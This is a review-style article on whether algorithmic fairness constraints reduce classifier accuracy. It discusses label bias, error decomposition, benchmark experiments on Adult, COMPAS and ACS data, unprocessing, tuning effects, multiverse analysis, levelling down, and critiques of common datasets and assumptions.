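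Researchers also disagree about what reweighting can correct. In these simulations, it was one of the two methods that overcompensated for missing people. *How to be fair?* (2024) finds that it corrects for selection but not for wrong labels, while Blum and Stangl prove that it can correct either fault on its own. The results probably differ because each work models the bias differently, so a proof about one kind of faulty data is weak evidence about another.

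### A group that is harder to predict

A tradeoff can come from the data even when every label is correct. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of this in which the feature, an exam score, is less informative for one group. In the advantaged group, unqualified people score 0 on average and qualified people score 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each average, and half of each group is qualified.

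The most accurate cut-offs are halfway between the averages, at 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. With these cut-offs, 2.3% of qualified people in the advantaged group fail the exam, compared with 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. To equalise recall without changing anything for the advantaged group, an examiner has to lower the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 2. This raises that group's false positive rate from 6.7% to 15.9% and its overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%.

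Dutta and colleagues prove that there is always some ideal version of the data on which the fair rule is also the most accurate one. In this example, if unqualified people in the disadvantaged group also averaged 0, a cut-off of 2 would be best for both groups. They argue that researchers should measure accuracy against such ideal data. But the labels in their model are true, so the lower cut-off still accepts more unqualified people. They also note that more than one ideal dataset can fit the same real one, so proving that one exists gives no information about the actual applicants.

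Another of their theorems, more useful in practice, shows that new information makes it easier to tell qualified from unqualified members of a group if and only if it helps predict the outcome beyond what the existing features reveal. Suppose the disadvantaged group takes a second test, on which qualified people average 2 and unqualified people average 1. Using this score along with the original one lowers the group's best achievable error rate from 6.7% to 5.7%.

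### Bias, variance and noise

Before spending time and money on more data, an organisation should find out why its model makes more errors about one group. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split each group's error into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. Bias, which here doesn't mean prejudice, is the error from using a type of model that can't fit the pattern. Variance is the error from learning on a limited sample, since a different sample would have produced a different model. The difference in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

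| Source of error | Group A | Group B | Gap | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8% | 10% | 2 points | New features |
| Bias | 1% | 3% | 2 points | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 1% | 5% | 4 points | More records, especially from group B |
| Total | 10% | 18% | 8 points | |

Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, equalising the errors requires either new information or a model that is worse than the best possible one. This tradeoff is real, but in the example it applies to only 2 of the 8 points in the gap. A manager who closed the whole gap with a fairness constraint would give up accuracy to remove the other 6 points, which a better model and more records could have removed while improving accuracy.

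They tried the method on census data, predicting which adults earned more than $50,000. The model missed different shares of high-earning men and women, and increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut that gap by 40%. But they projected that the gap in false positive rates would stay at about 8 points even with unlimited data of the same kind. That was already the gap with the full dataset (11.1% for men and 3.3% for women).

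They looked for subgroups with large gaps in error rates to see where new features might help. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% and 46%. They suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories. In a separate test on the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients, the model's error rate in predicting deaths among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so collecting more information about cancer patients in particular might help.

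But the split is hard to measure. Analysts can estimate variance by retraining a model on different samples, but as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, they often can't estimate noise or bias directly because they don't have the best possible classifier. On the census data, one method put the lowest achievable error rate for men between 0.1% and 4%, and another put it between 10% and 19%. Chen and colleagues also leave wrong labels out of their analysis. If managers consistently mark qualified people as unqualified, training a model on more of their records will only make it better at reproducing those mistakes.

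### When the available features make a tradeoff unavoidable

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) examines how features shape the fairness-accuracy frontier. It measures accuracy separately for each group, and fairness by the gap between the groups' error rates. In one example, the only feature is a yes-or-no test that is correct for 75% of group A and 67% of group B.

| Rule | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
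|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 25% | 33% | 8 points |
| Ignore the test and guess | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Follow the test for B, but guess for a third of A | 33% | 33% | 0 |

A designer who doesn't know which group each person belongs to can close the gap only by making the predictions useless for everybody. One who does know can instead make them worse for group A alone. Neither option helps group B, whose error rate is already as low as this test allows.

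Liang and colleagues call such features group-skewed, because one group has the lower error rate even under the rule that suits the other group best. With group-balanced features, each group has the lower error rate under its own best rule. A lender's data on changes of address might work this way if high-income borrowers move for better jobs and low-income borrowers move after evictions. Liang and colleagues prove that with balanced features, a designer can always narrow the gap in error rates without raising both groups' rates, though one group's rate may still rise. With skewed features, raising both may be the only way to narrow the gap further, so a new feature that turned a skewed set into a balanced one would remove any need to do so.

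They also consider a regulator who controls the features while someone else builds the model. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) restates their result that if the permitted features are strictly balanced, banning group membership makes things worse however the regulator weighs fairness against accuracy. If the model may use group membership, completely banning any other feature that affects decisions, such as test scores in college admissions, is also worse than blurring it.

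These arguments for more information depend on correct labels. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows that when labels are biased, a model with fewer, better-chosen features can predict the true outcome more accurately. For instance, a person's neighbourhood may help predict arrests because police patrol it heavily, but adding it to a model could make predictions of crime worse.

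### How to tell whether the labels are wrong

The employer's records would look exactly the same if the managers had made no mistakes and only 35 people in group B were qualified. Selecting 50 people from each group would then lower true accuracy from 100% to 92.5%. Anyone who claims that fairness will improve accuracy because the labels are biased therefore needs evidence from outside the records. Blum and Stangl point to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates, and to randomised experiments on how employers treat résumés.

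Researchers can sometimes check the labels directly. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses celebrity photographs whose annotators disagreed about details such as whether a person's mouth was slightly open. Training on cleaned labels instead of the originals improved F1 by about 10%. A model that explicitly represented how the labelling errors arose achieved part of that gain without the cleaned labels.

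In lending and hiring, the missing labels often belong to people the organisation turned away. It can collect such labels by accepting some applicants just below its cut-off and seeing how they do. However, *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proves that a fairness constraint can slow this process. If the constraint lowers a group's cut-off, a narrower range of applicants is left to explore below it, so the data take longer to correct.

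Analysts who can't get better labels can still calculate how much the errors might matter. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that, for some fairness metrics, the true gap between groups is at most the measured gap plus the difference in the groups' label errors. The employer's records show a 15-point gap in the share of people who are qualified. If up to 15% of group B's labels could be wrong in either direction, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to 30 points.

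The assumed direction of the label errors also matters. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) analyses the COMPAS data assuming first that some people reoffended without getting caught, and then, less realistically, that some recorded reoffenders were innocent. Demographic parity was less sensitive to label errors than metrics that use the labels, which makes it easier to measure but not necessarily the right constraint to impose.

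A fairness method may fail to make a model fairer when the labels are biased. In *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025), the existing method FairBatch had an accuracy of 80.3% on face photographs with 20% label bias, compared with 84.8% for ordinary training, and its demographic parity gap was no smaller.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026) found more obvious failures in fixes for early-warning software that makes predictions about students. One fix brought recall for all gender groups within 5 points of each other by giving almost everyone a positive prediction. The false positive rate rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. Two other fixes assumed that the smaller group was disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but they already received positive predictions more often than domestic students.

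## Experiments on public benchmark datasets

Most published estimates of how much fairness reduces accuracy come from experiments in which researchers apply a fairness method to a public dataset and plot the results.

### The standard experiment

These experiments start with a table in which each row describes a person and one column holds the label. The most popular is Adult, 1994 census data on about 49,000 people, which Zhao and Gordon used to predict high earnings. The COMPAS data from Broward County cover about 7,200 defendants. The newer ACS sets come from the 2018 American Community Survey and have 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each. Depending on the set, the label is whether a person has a high income, a job, public health insurance, a long commute or a new address.

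Many fairness methods train a model to make this sum as small as possible:

average prediction error + λ × unfairness.

λ sets the strength of the fairness penalty, and a value of zero gives an ordinary model. The researcher trains a model at each of several chosen values of λ and tests it on people who were not in the training data. Each model becomes one dot on a chart of accuracy against the gap between groups, and the line through the best dots is the benchmark curve. Other methods change the data before training or the thresholds afterwards, but their strength can also be adjusted, and they produce the same kind of chart.

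### Two methods from 2026

Arthur and colleagues, whose naive Bayes method blends shared and group-specific estimates, also give each group its own threshold. They propose that accuracy and fairness are linked by a fixed product:

fairness × accuracy = K,

where K is a constant for each dataset. Fairness here is a score that combines several metrics and equals 1 when all of them are ideal. Their own results don't fit the equation. (Framingham is a study of heart disease.)

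| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, fair model | Fairness, ordinary model | Fairness, fair model | Product, ordinary model | Product, fair model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 67.0% | 71.4% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| COMPAS | 89.0% | 82.3% | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Framingham | 63.1% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Accuracy on Adult rose along with fairness. If the product of the two had stayed at 0.52, accuracy would have fallen to 57%. The combined score also doesn't show the conflict between metrics. On Adult, the gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 14 points to zero, but the gap in recall grew from 3 points to 22 and the gap in false positive rates grew from 1 point to 15.

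The accuracies Arthur and colleagues report are hard to compare with those in other papers because they resampled their data to balance the outcomes. In their Adult test set, 59% of people earn more than $50,000, compared with 24% in the original data. On COMPAS, their ordinary model is 89% accurate, while an ordinary neural network in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?* (Islam, Pan and Foulds, 2021) is 69% accurate. This kind of resampling can remove people who don't fit the pattern, which would make the rest easier to predict.

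An organisation that wants to change a model's balance between fairness and accuracy usually has to train a new one, which takes a lot of computation if the model is large. Changing the group thresholds takes little computation, but it may lose more accuracy than retraining would. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) train the model once, in a way that makes later threshold changes work better.

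Suppose demographic parity requires raising one group's cut-off from 50% to 70%. Everyone in that group with a probability between 50% and 70% then gets a "no", even though a "yes" is more likely to be right. If most of these people are just below 70%, lowering the cut-off slightly, to 67%, recovers most of the lost accuracy. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train the model to place people near the fairest cut-off, while still penalising it for wrong predictions.

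The experiments compared methods by the area between each method's curve and the worst corner of the chart, so a larger area is better. The results are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Group thresholds alone | New method | Better of two methods that need retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.755 |
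| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.841 |

The new method beat group thresholds on average on all four datasets, but on Adult and COMPAS the results varied between runs by about as much as the methods differed. It was also the best of the five methods tested on a second measure, which penalises bad models anywhere along the curve, though on Adult it barely beat group thresholds (0.251 against 0.253, where lower is better). The method covers demographic parity but not equalized odds.

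### Unprocessing

Any comparison like this can mislead if the methods start from models of different quality. For example, a team might publish a new fairness method and use the equalized odds gap to compare it with group thresholds on an older model. Cruz and Hardt designed unprocessing to deal with this problem.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, no fairness adjustment | 78% | 15 points |
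| Old model, group thresholds | 75% | 0 |
| New method | 79% | 5 points |
| New method, unprocessed | 82% | 16 points |
| New method's scores, group thresholds | 80% | 5 points |

The new method's apparent 4-point accuracy gain over group thresholds rests on an unequal comparison. The team required the thresholds to close the gap completely but allowed its own method a gap of 5 points. The two methods also started from different scores.

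To unprocess the new method, an analyst keeps its scores and discards its decisions. The analyst then picks the most accurate threshold for each group, ignoring fairness. This gives 82% accuracy, compared with 78% for the old model, so the new method had better scores to begin with. Finally, the analyst applies group thresholds to the same scores, allowing the same 5-point gap. This gives 80% accuracy, which is higher than that of the new method's own decisions.

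In each of their 11 tests, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models, with 50 randomly chosen settings for each of 20 combinations of model type and fairness method. They used a separate part of the data to pick the most accurate unprocessed model and to set its group thresholds for each allowed gap, in steps of one point. As on the census data, no other method beat these thresholds on a survey of medical care, although the margins of error were wider there.

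On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt point out that some fairness methods use much more computing, and one took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. Part of the advantage may come from this extra computing, so the result isn't clear evidence that fairness improves accuracy.

The choice of groups also changed the results. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points when the researchers compared four racial groups, and 16 points when they compared only white and Black people. On two other tasks, the gap between white and Black people was under 1 point before anyone tried to reduce it. A fairness method tested on those tasks would appear to achieve near-equality without losing accuracy.

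Cruz and Hardt tested only equalized odds, and only on tabular data. They expect thresholds to work well when a model's scores are already close to the best possible, which is more likely with a large table than with photographs or a small dataset. Sakata and Fukuchi's results fit this, since their method gained least over thresholds on the Adult table and most on the CelebA photographs. Unprocessing Sakata and Fukuchi's models would show how much of the CelebA gain came from better scores.

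### How close the curves come to the frontier

Cruz and Hardt compared methods with each other, so all of them could still be far from the best possible. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) estimated the best tradeoff between fairness and accuracy that any model could achieve. They call unfairness aleatoric if, because of the data, even the best possible model would have to lose accuracy to reduce it, and epistemic if it comes from how people build models.

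Wang and colleagues work with error rates because nobody can check every possible model. For any model, these rates give the chance of each prediction for each combination of group and true outcome. Some sets of rates are impossible because the available features don't contain enough information. The researchers start with every conceivable set and find the most accurate one that meets the fairness requirement. If no model could produce it, they add a rule that excludes it and search again. Apart from estimation error, the resulting accuracy estimate stays at or above the true frontier and gets closer to it as they add rules. Real models can only lie on or below the frontier, so the frontier must lie between the estimate and the best existing method.

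On Adult and COMPAS, that space was very small. Two leading fairness methods came close to the estimated limit for equalized odds when they started from a very accurate model. Wang and colleagues conclude that inventing more methods for these datasets will bring diminishing returns. However, they trained and tested on the same records to imitate unlimited data, so their results leave out the extra errors a model makes on new people. The frontier estimates based on soft labels, described earlier, also showed more room for improvement in several recent methods.

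Wang and colleagues then deleted some of the data. In Adult, they deleted each value in men's records with a probability of 10%, and each value in women's records with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70%. They filled each gap with the most common value in that column. In COMPAS, they did the same with white and African-American defendants. As they deleted more of one group's data, the estimated frontier fell, and so did the performance of the fairness method they tested. An analyst with only the altered data would see a steep tradeoff and might blame the fairness requirement, when the remedy is to collect the missing information. Because the deletions were artificial, the experiment doesn't show how much of the tradeoff in any real dataset comes from missing data.

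### Tuning and random seeds

Before training a model, a researcher chooses settings such as how fast it learns and how many records it processes at a time. A "seed" determines the random numbers that training starts from. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) examined how much these choices affect comparisons between fairness methods. They took seven methods and seven datasets from an existing benchmark. That benchmark had used a single group of settings and ranked one method, HSIC, as the best overall. They tried seven groups of settings for each dataset, and also varied the seed and how strongly each method enforced fairness.

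On the Adult dataset, other methods did as well as HSIC or better when the training settings changed. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to train properly, while two that had looked mediocre scored well on fairness. When Ganesh and colleagues kept only the best models from each method, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on a small German credit dataset.

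How researchers encode the data may also affect the results. One method, LAFTR, did poorly on most datasets but well on COMPAS. The benchmark turns each category, such as a type of job, into its own column, which leaves COMPAS with the fewest columns. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the extra columns hurt LAFTR's performance on the other datasets, but they did not test this.

They also found that the tradeoff varied by dataset. Accuracy clearly fell as models approached demographic parity on Adult, COMPAS and another census dataset, but many of the other datasets showed no such pattern. Because Adult and COMPAS are so widely used, the literature may make the tradeoff seem more common than it is.

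Islam and colleagues used tuning to look for fairness gains that didn't reduce accuracy. They first trained 96 ordinary neural networks with different settings and kept the most accurate. Then they trained 960 networks with a fairness method, using each of the same 96 groups of settings at ten fairness strengths, and kept the fairest one that was at least as accurate on a validation set as the ordinary network they had kept. The table shows the results on new data for one of the two fairness methods they tried.

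| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, fair model | Gap in selection rates, ordinary model | Gap in selection rates, fair model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 69.4% | 14.5 points (race) | 2.6 points |
| Adult | 85.4% | 85.6% | 18.4 points (gender) | 14.9 points |
| Bank marketing | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.0 point (age) | 0.8 points |
| Patient records | 86.0% | 86.4% | 39.7 points (age) | 38.9 points |

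The gap almost closed on COMPAS but hardly changed on the patient records. Islam and colleagues found that ordinary networks overfitted the COMPAS data, learning quirks of the training records that didn't apply to other people. The fairness penalty reduced this overfitting, so it could also improve accuracy.

These gains show that the ordinary model was not on the frontier, but the comparison favoured the fair models, which had ten times as many chances to succeed. The accuracy gain on COMPAS amounts to about nine people out of 1,444, which could easily be luck. The gains also depended on searching all the settings again. When Islam and colleagues kept the best ordinary model's settings and changed only the fairness strength, they found no improvement in fairness without a loss of accuracy on the validation data for Adult or bank marketing.

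Including fairness as a goal when searching for model settings can also make models fairer with only a small loss in performance. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, searched for settings that did well on both fairness and performance, using data on bank-account fraud and three public datasets. Without using more resources for training, they found models that were 111% fairer on average and performed 6% worse than those found by searching for performance alone.

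### Thousands of versions of one experiment

Researchers make other choices besides tuning. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) used multiverse analysis, a technique from psychology in which researchers run an analysis in every reasonable way and report all the results. Their task was to predict which low-income Americans under 65 had public health insurance. They listed nine decisions, including whether to use race as a feature, whether to drop small racial groups from the training data, how to group ages and incomes, which type of model to use and how many people to select. Combining all the options gave 61,440 versions of the experiment.

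The equalized odds gap ranged from 0 to 100 points across these versions, and accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. More accurate versions tended to have slightly larger gaps (correlation 0.19). Most versions had similar F1 scores but very different gaps, so a researcher could often have reduced the gap a lot without lowering the F1 score. There was a slight tradeoff between fairness and balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome.

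The most influential decision was how to split records into training and test sets, which few papers discuss. Researchers can split them at random or make sure that both sets have the same mix of outcomes or racial groups. This choice alone explained 37.5% of the variation in the gap. Its interaction with the cut-off explained another 31.3%, and the cut-off alone explained 8.1%. Five repetitions with different seeds gave very similar results.

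Small groups may be part of the reason. Simson and colleagues measured fairness by the largest gap between any two of nine racial groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data. A few people in that group can determine the model's fairness score. The ranking of decisions might therefore differ considerably on another task or with fewer groups.

In a second study, Simson and colleagues left each model unchanged and varied only how they tested it. They could merge all minority groups into one, leave out small groups, or test on part of the population, such as residents of Los Angeles. These options gave 28 ways to test the same model. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest gaps were at least 90 points apart. One fairly typical model had a gap of 64 points in the original test and close to zero in the test that made it look fairest. The researchers call deliberately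 using such choices "fairness hacking", and recommend that developers publish the full range of results.

### Levelling down

A model can also reach parity by serving the better-off group worse, which is called levelling down. Suppose a model's recall is 80% in group A and 60% in group B, with a false positive rate of 20% in both. The developer could ignore the scores of a random third of group A and select 20% of those people at random. Recall in group A would fall to 60%, and both rates would then be equal across the groups. The developer could instead lower the threshold for group B until its recall reaches 80%, which in this example raises its false positive rate to 60%.

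| Model | Recall, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Accuracy | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80%, 60% | 20%, 20% | 75% | 20 points |
| Random decisions in group A | 60%, 60% | 20%, 20% | 70% | 0 |
| Lower threshold in group B | 80%, 80% | 20%, 60% | 70% | 0 |

The last two models would be the same point on a chart of accuracy against the recall gap. Random decisions make the model miss 20 more people in group A without finding anyone new in group B. The lower threshold finds 20 more people in group B who have the outcome, but also selects 40 more who don't. For group B, the lower threshold is clearly better if the model is used to decide who gets a tutor, but it may be much worse if the model is used to decide who goes to jail.

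Equalized odds rules out the lower threshold because the false positive rates differ. Cruz and Hardt explain that exact equalized odds, which is achieved by making some decisions at random, can hold every group but one below its best accuracy. In one of their examples, allowing a 5-point gap removed the need for random decisions. Smola and Smola measured a case of the same problem, in which all the loss fell on the group that was easier to predict. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the fall in overall accuracy in their missing-data experiment to the requirement that the model do equally well for both groups, even when it has much less information about one of them.

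A researcher can reveal levelling down by publishing each group's error rates before and after the change, alongside the curve.

### What can be read from a benchmark curve

A benchmark curve may overstate the real tradeoff between fairness and accuracy, because better tuning or a better starting model might reduce the accuracy lost. Work by Cruz and Hardt and by Wang and colleagues suggests that good methods leave little avoidable loss on large, complete tabular datasets. The loss that remains on these datasets comes mostly from the data, the labels and the chosen metric. There is less evidence of this for photographs and small datasets.

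The accuracy-fairness curve can't show whether an organisation would lose accuracy by adopting a fairer model, because most benchmarks don't include a system already in use. In the Adult dataset, for example, the task is to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and no organisation uses that prediction to make decisions about them. Critics doubt the relevance of such datasets for other reasons as well.

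Two models at the same point on the curve can make different predictions for the same person. Ganesh and colleagues measured the share of people whose predictions differed among several comparable models. On the Adult dataset, this was 17% with ordinary training and between 28% and 47% with the seven fairness methods.

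## Reviews of the research literature

Smith and colleagues name two criticisms of research on fairness-accuracy tradeoffs. Researchers often improvise a fix and apply it at a single step of the pipeline, and they often use data and metrics that have little to do with real decisions. Either practice could make a tradeoff look larger or more common than it is. Other critics object to treating fairness and accuracy as opposing goals at all.

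### Where researchers apply their fixes

Black and colleagues searched eight conferences for papers published from about 2018 to 2022 whose titles, abstracts or keywords mentioned fairness, discrimination, disparity or equity. They added widely cited papers from elsewhere, which brought the total to about 1,000. They inspected each paper and kept about 300 that dealt with unfairness arising at a particular step of the pipeline.

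These papers concentrate on statistical modelling, the step at which researchers choose and train a model. Most of the fixes for this step add a fairness constraint to the training or adjust the predictions afterwards. Few papers examine whether an organisation should build a model at all, how it should turn its goal into something to predict, or what happens once the model is running. Only 52 papers, or 17%, offered a way to measure whether a choice would make a model unfair.

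Black and colleagues cite medical research on a neglected step in model development, filling in missing values. Different ways of doing this produced models with similar overall performance but different accuracy gaps between groups. A hospital with those models could choose the one with the smallest accuracy gap and lose almost no overall performance.

### How a fix at the wrong step creates a tradeoff

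Black and colleagues warn that matching records by name can fail more often for people with multi-part surnames. Suppose the matching fails in the school district from the earlier example, mostly for students in group B. These students' absences are missing from the model's data, so it gives them low scores and misses half of the group's 20 dropouts. The district could lower group B's threshold or repair the records.

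| | Dropouts found in group B (of 20) | Others wrongly selected (of 80) | Accuracy in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| Lower threshold | 15 | 25 | 70% |
| Repaired records | 15 | 10 | 85% |

Lowering the threshold and repairing the records both raise group B's recall to 75%, the same as group A's. An analyst who tried only the lower threshold would report that equal opportunity lowers group B's accuracy by 10 points, although repairing the records would have raised it by 5.

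Black and colleagues cite a study of American tax audits as evidence that fixes at the wrong step cause tradeoffs in practice. Their own survey can't show how often this happens, because they counted and classified papers without repeating any of the experiments. Even if researchers all worked on the same step, the tradeoffs they measured could be real. To show that a published tradeoff came from intervening at only one step, someone would have to find a fix elsewhere in the pipeline that avoids the loss on the same prediction problem.

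Wilms and Heitz's theorem helps explain when such a repair is possible. Work on the whole pipeline can move the frontier only if it changes the population, the label or the available information, as repairing the records does.

Fixes at other steps can also reduce accuracy or fairness. Black and colleagues describe a method that automatically selected only features that improved accuracy without making the model less fair, but the model's accuracy fell considerably. They also cite work in which collecting extra examples to correct an unrepresentative sample made models less fair, because the labels were biased too. Most papers study one problem at a time, so little is known about how several fixes interact. Searching for a fairer model can also be slow. Investigators looking for a fairer version of the lender Upstart's model tried many combinations of features, and Upstart had updated the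 model before they finished.

### Can people find the cause?

Black and colleagues also studied whether people who know about the pipeline can work out where a problem started, using a class of 37 graduate students who had all taken at least one machine-learning course. After a 45-minute lecture with examples of how each step can cause harm, the students formed small teams and chose a subject such as lending or child welfare. They had 30 minutes to discuss a prediction task, a harm it might cause, the likely source of that harm and a remedy. Each student wrote down answers.

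Many struggled with the first question. Some of those working on organ transplants wanted to predict who *should* receive an organ, while others wanted to predict who *would* receive one. The child welfare team suggested that their model harmed Black families because it recorded race only as white, Black or other, but coarse categories would not explain harm to Black families in particular. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more comprehensive data, which is reasonable but too vague to act on.

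The students had chosen a course on ethics and machine learning, so they were probably more interested in these problems than most programmers. But they had no model or data to examine, and the exercise had no comparison group. It suggests that a lecture isn't enough to teach people to diagnose unfairness, but it is weaker evidence of what a professional team with months and full records could do. Black and colleagues report similar difficulties among practitioners they have worked with. They offer a list of questions for each step, which they call pipeline cards, but were still testing it when they published.

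### Datasets with no decision attached

Smith and colleagues cite Wagstaff's *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) for the criticism that data and metrics are cut off from real uses. That paper is about machine learning in general. Wagstaff surveyed 152 papers from a leading 2011 conference. Of the 148 with experiments, 34 used only artificial data or datasets from a popular public archive, and just one interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from. Wagstaff also objects to comparing accuracy across subjects, because 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

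That survey is too old and too general to establish anything about fairness research, but later work found that the field also relies on a few datasets. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) lists Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset as the field's usual benchmarks.

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the Adult dataset. They traced the dataset to a 1994 Census Bureau survey and rebuilt it with each person's actual income, which let them move the $50,000 cut-off that defines the label. The median income that year was $26,000. Overall, 24% of people earned more than $50,000, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did, so a model that predicted "no" for every woman would be right about 89% of the time. An ordinary model was 85% accurate overall, 91% for Black people and 93% for women, whereas in most applications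 models do worse for disadvantaged groups.

Ding and colleagues then tried income cut-offs from $6,000 to $70,000 with three fairness methods, which changed the data, the training or the final decisions. Achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity lowered accuracy much more when the cut-off was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. The standard version of the most popular benchmark uses the $50,000 cut-off, so it makes the tradeoff look smaller, although people who distrust benchmarks often suspect them of exaggerating it.

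When Ding and colleagues applied the same methods to newer income data from each US state, the changes in accuracy and fairness also differed widely between states. A model trained in one state and used in another could become more or less accurate, and more or less fair. Larger datasets didn't reliably narrow the gaps between groups, although more records had narrowed one of the gaps that Chen and colleagues measured.

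Ding and colleagues created the ACS datasets used in several of the experiments above to replace Adult. The datasets are better documented than Adult and cover every state over five years, but like Adult, they are not tied to any real decision.

### Errors in the COMPAS data

The COMPAS data come from a real decision, but they have other faults. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing mistake in the files that record whether defendants reoffended within two years. Among people it couldn't follow for the full two years, ProPublica kept those who had reoffended and left out the rest. If 30 of 100 such people reoffended, the files would contain only those 30. This makes reoffending look more common than it was. Zhao and Gordon's bound and Chouldechova's identity both use base rates, so the mistake affects any calculation that takes base rates from these files.

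Bao, Zhou and colleagues raise broader objections in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021). Arrest data are biased, and nobody has a reliable record of who actually reoffended to correct them against. The records of race contain errors, and racial bias may affect other features, such as criminal history. Officials also differ in how they use risk scores. A method that makes predictions fairer on these data may therefore not make courts any fairer. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's datasets, repeats advice against using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods.

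Researchers have mostly kept using COMPAS. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) does so for a common reason, to let readers compare its method with the earlier one it improves on, which was tested on COMPAS. The paper accepts Bao and colleagues' concerns and presents its results only as a technical comparison. That is a fair use of the data, but such results can't establish how much accuracy a court would lose. Three of the 2026 papers described earlier, by Arthur and colleagues, Sakata and Fukuchi, and Smola and Smola, also used COMPAS, along with Adult.

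### Assumptions behind the optimisation problem

Cooper and Abrams question an assumption that many papers make before running any experiment, that fairness means strict equality between groups on some measure. They argue that fairness sometimes requires unequal treatment, as when affirmative action makes allowances for applicants who had fewer opportunities. This objection applies to some metrics more than others, since demographic parity can itself require different cut-offs for different groups.

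Researchers also tend to judge each decision on its own. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, for example, count only the immediate harms and benefits of detaining someone. If detention makes a person more likely to be arrested later, a policy that looks accurate at first could help cause the arrests that later models are trained on.

Their broadest argument is that the tradeoff can be a tautology. If past discrimination shaped the labels, then "accuracy" partly measures agreement with that discrimination, and researchers are trading fairness against unfairness. Wick and colleagues' simulations showed that the size of this effect depends on how many labels are wrong.

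Cooper and Abrams also criticise a popular proposal, made by Chen and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues, to collect more information about groups for whom a model works badly. In the United States, that can mean more surveillance of people whom the authorities already watch closely. The burden also varies from person to person. Transgender people, for example, may face discrimination if they disclose their gender identity. Cooper and Abrams suggest deciding how much surveillance is acceptable and asking whether a few good features would be enough. A chart of accuracy against fairness leaves out these harms, but more data could still improve both accuracy and fairness.

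They argue from selected examples, so their paper can't show how common these assumptions are. They recommend that researchers state such assumptions and check whether their conclusions change under different ones.

### Accurate about what?

The belief in a general tradeoff has spread beyond research. In the draft conference paper *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, law professor Cofone (2025) quotes a 2023 funding call from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that refers to "well-studied trade-offs between accuracy and fairness". Cofone calls the idea of a general tradeoff a myth because accuracy always depends on which variable a model predicts.

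An employer wants to know who would be a good employee, but it may only have records of whom it hired. A model trained on those records learns to find people who resemble past recruits. A fairness constraint that makes the model worse at this could make it better at finding good employees. Similarly, courts care about whether defendants will commit crimes, but their data record arrests. Cofone cites research showing that police are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones, and argues that this bias extends to violent crime, where Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected it to matter less. If Cofone is right, the true loss in public safety in Broward County may be smaller than they estimated.

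Cofone accepts that a tradeoff is real when the fairness metric doesn't incorporate accuracy and the predicted variable is both unbiased and closely tied to what the decision-maker cares about. The draft's main example is a model trained on biopsy results to detect skin cancer from photographs. Melanoma is more common among people with lighter skin, so to achieve demographic parity, the model would have to send more healthy people with darker skin for biopsies or miss more cancers in people with lighter skin.

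Real tradeoffs are more common than these conditions imply. Equalized odds and equal precision can conflict with accuracy, although Cofone says this is impossible because they are defined in terms of correct predictions. They require performance to be equal, not good. In the earlier exam and bank examples, equalising recall or precision led to worse decisions even though no labels were wrong.

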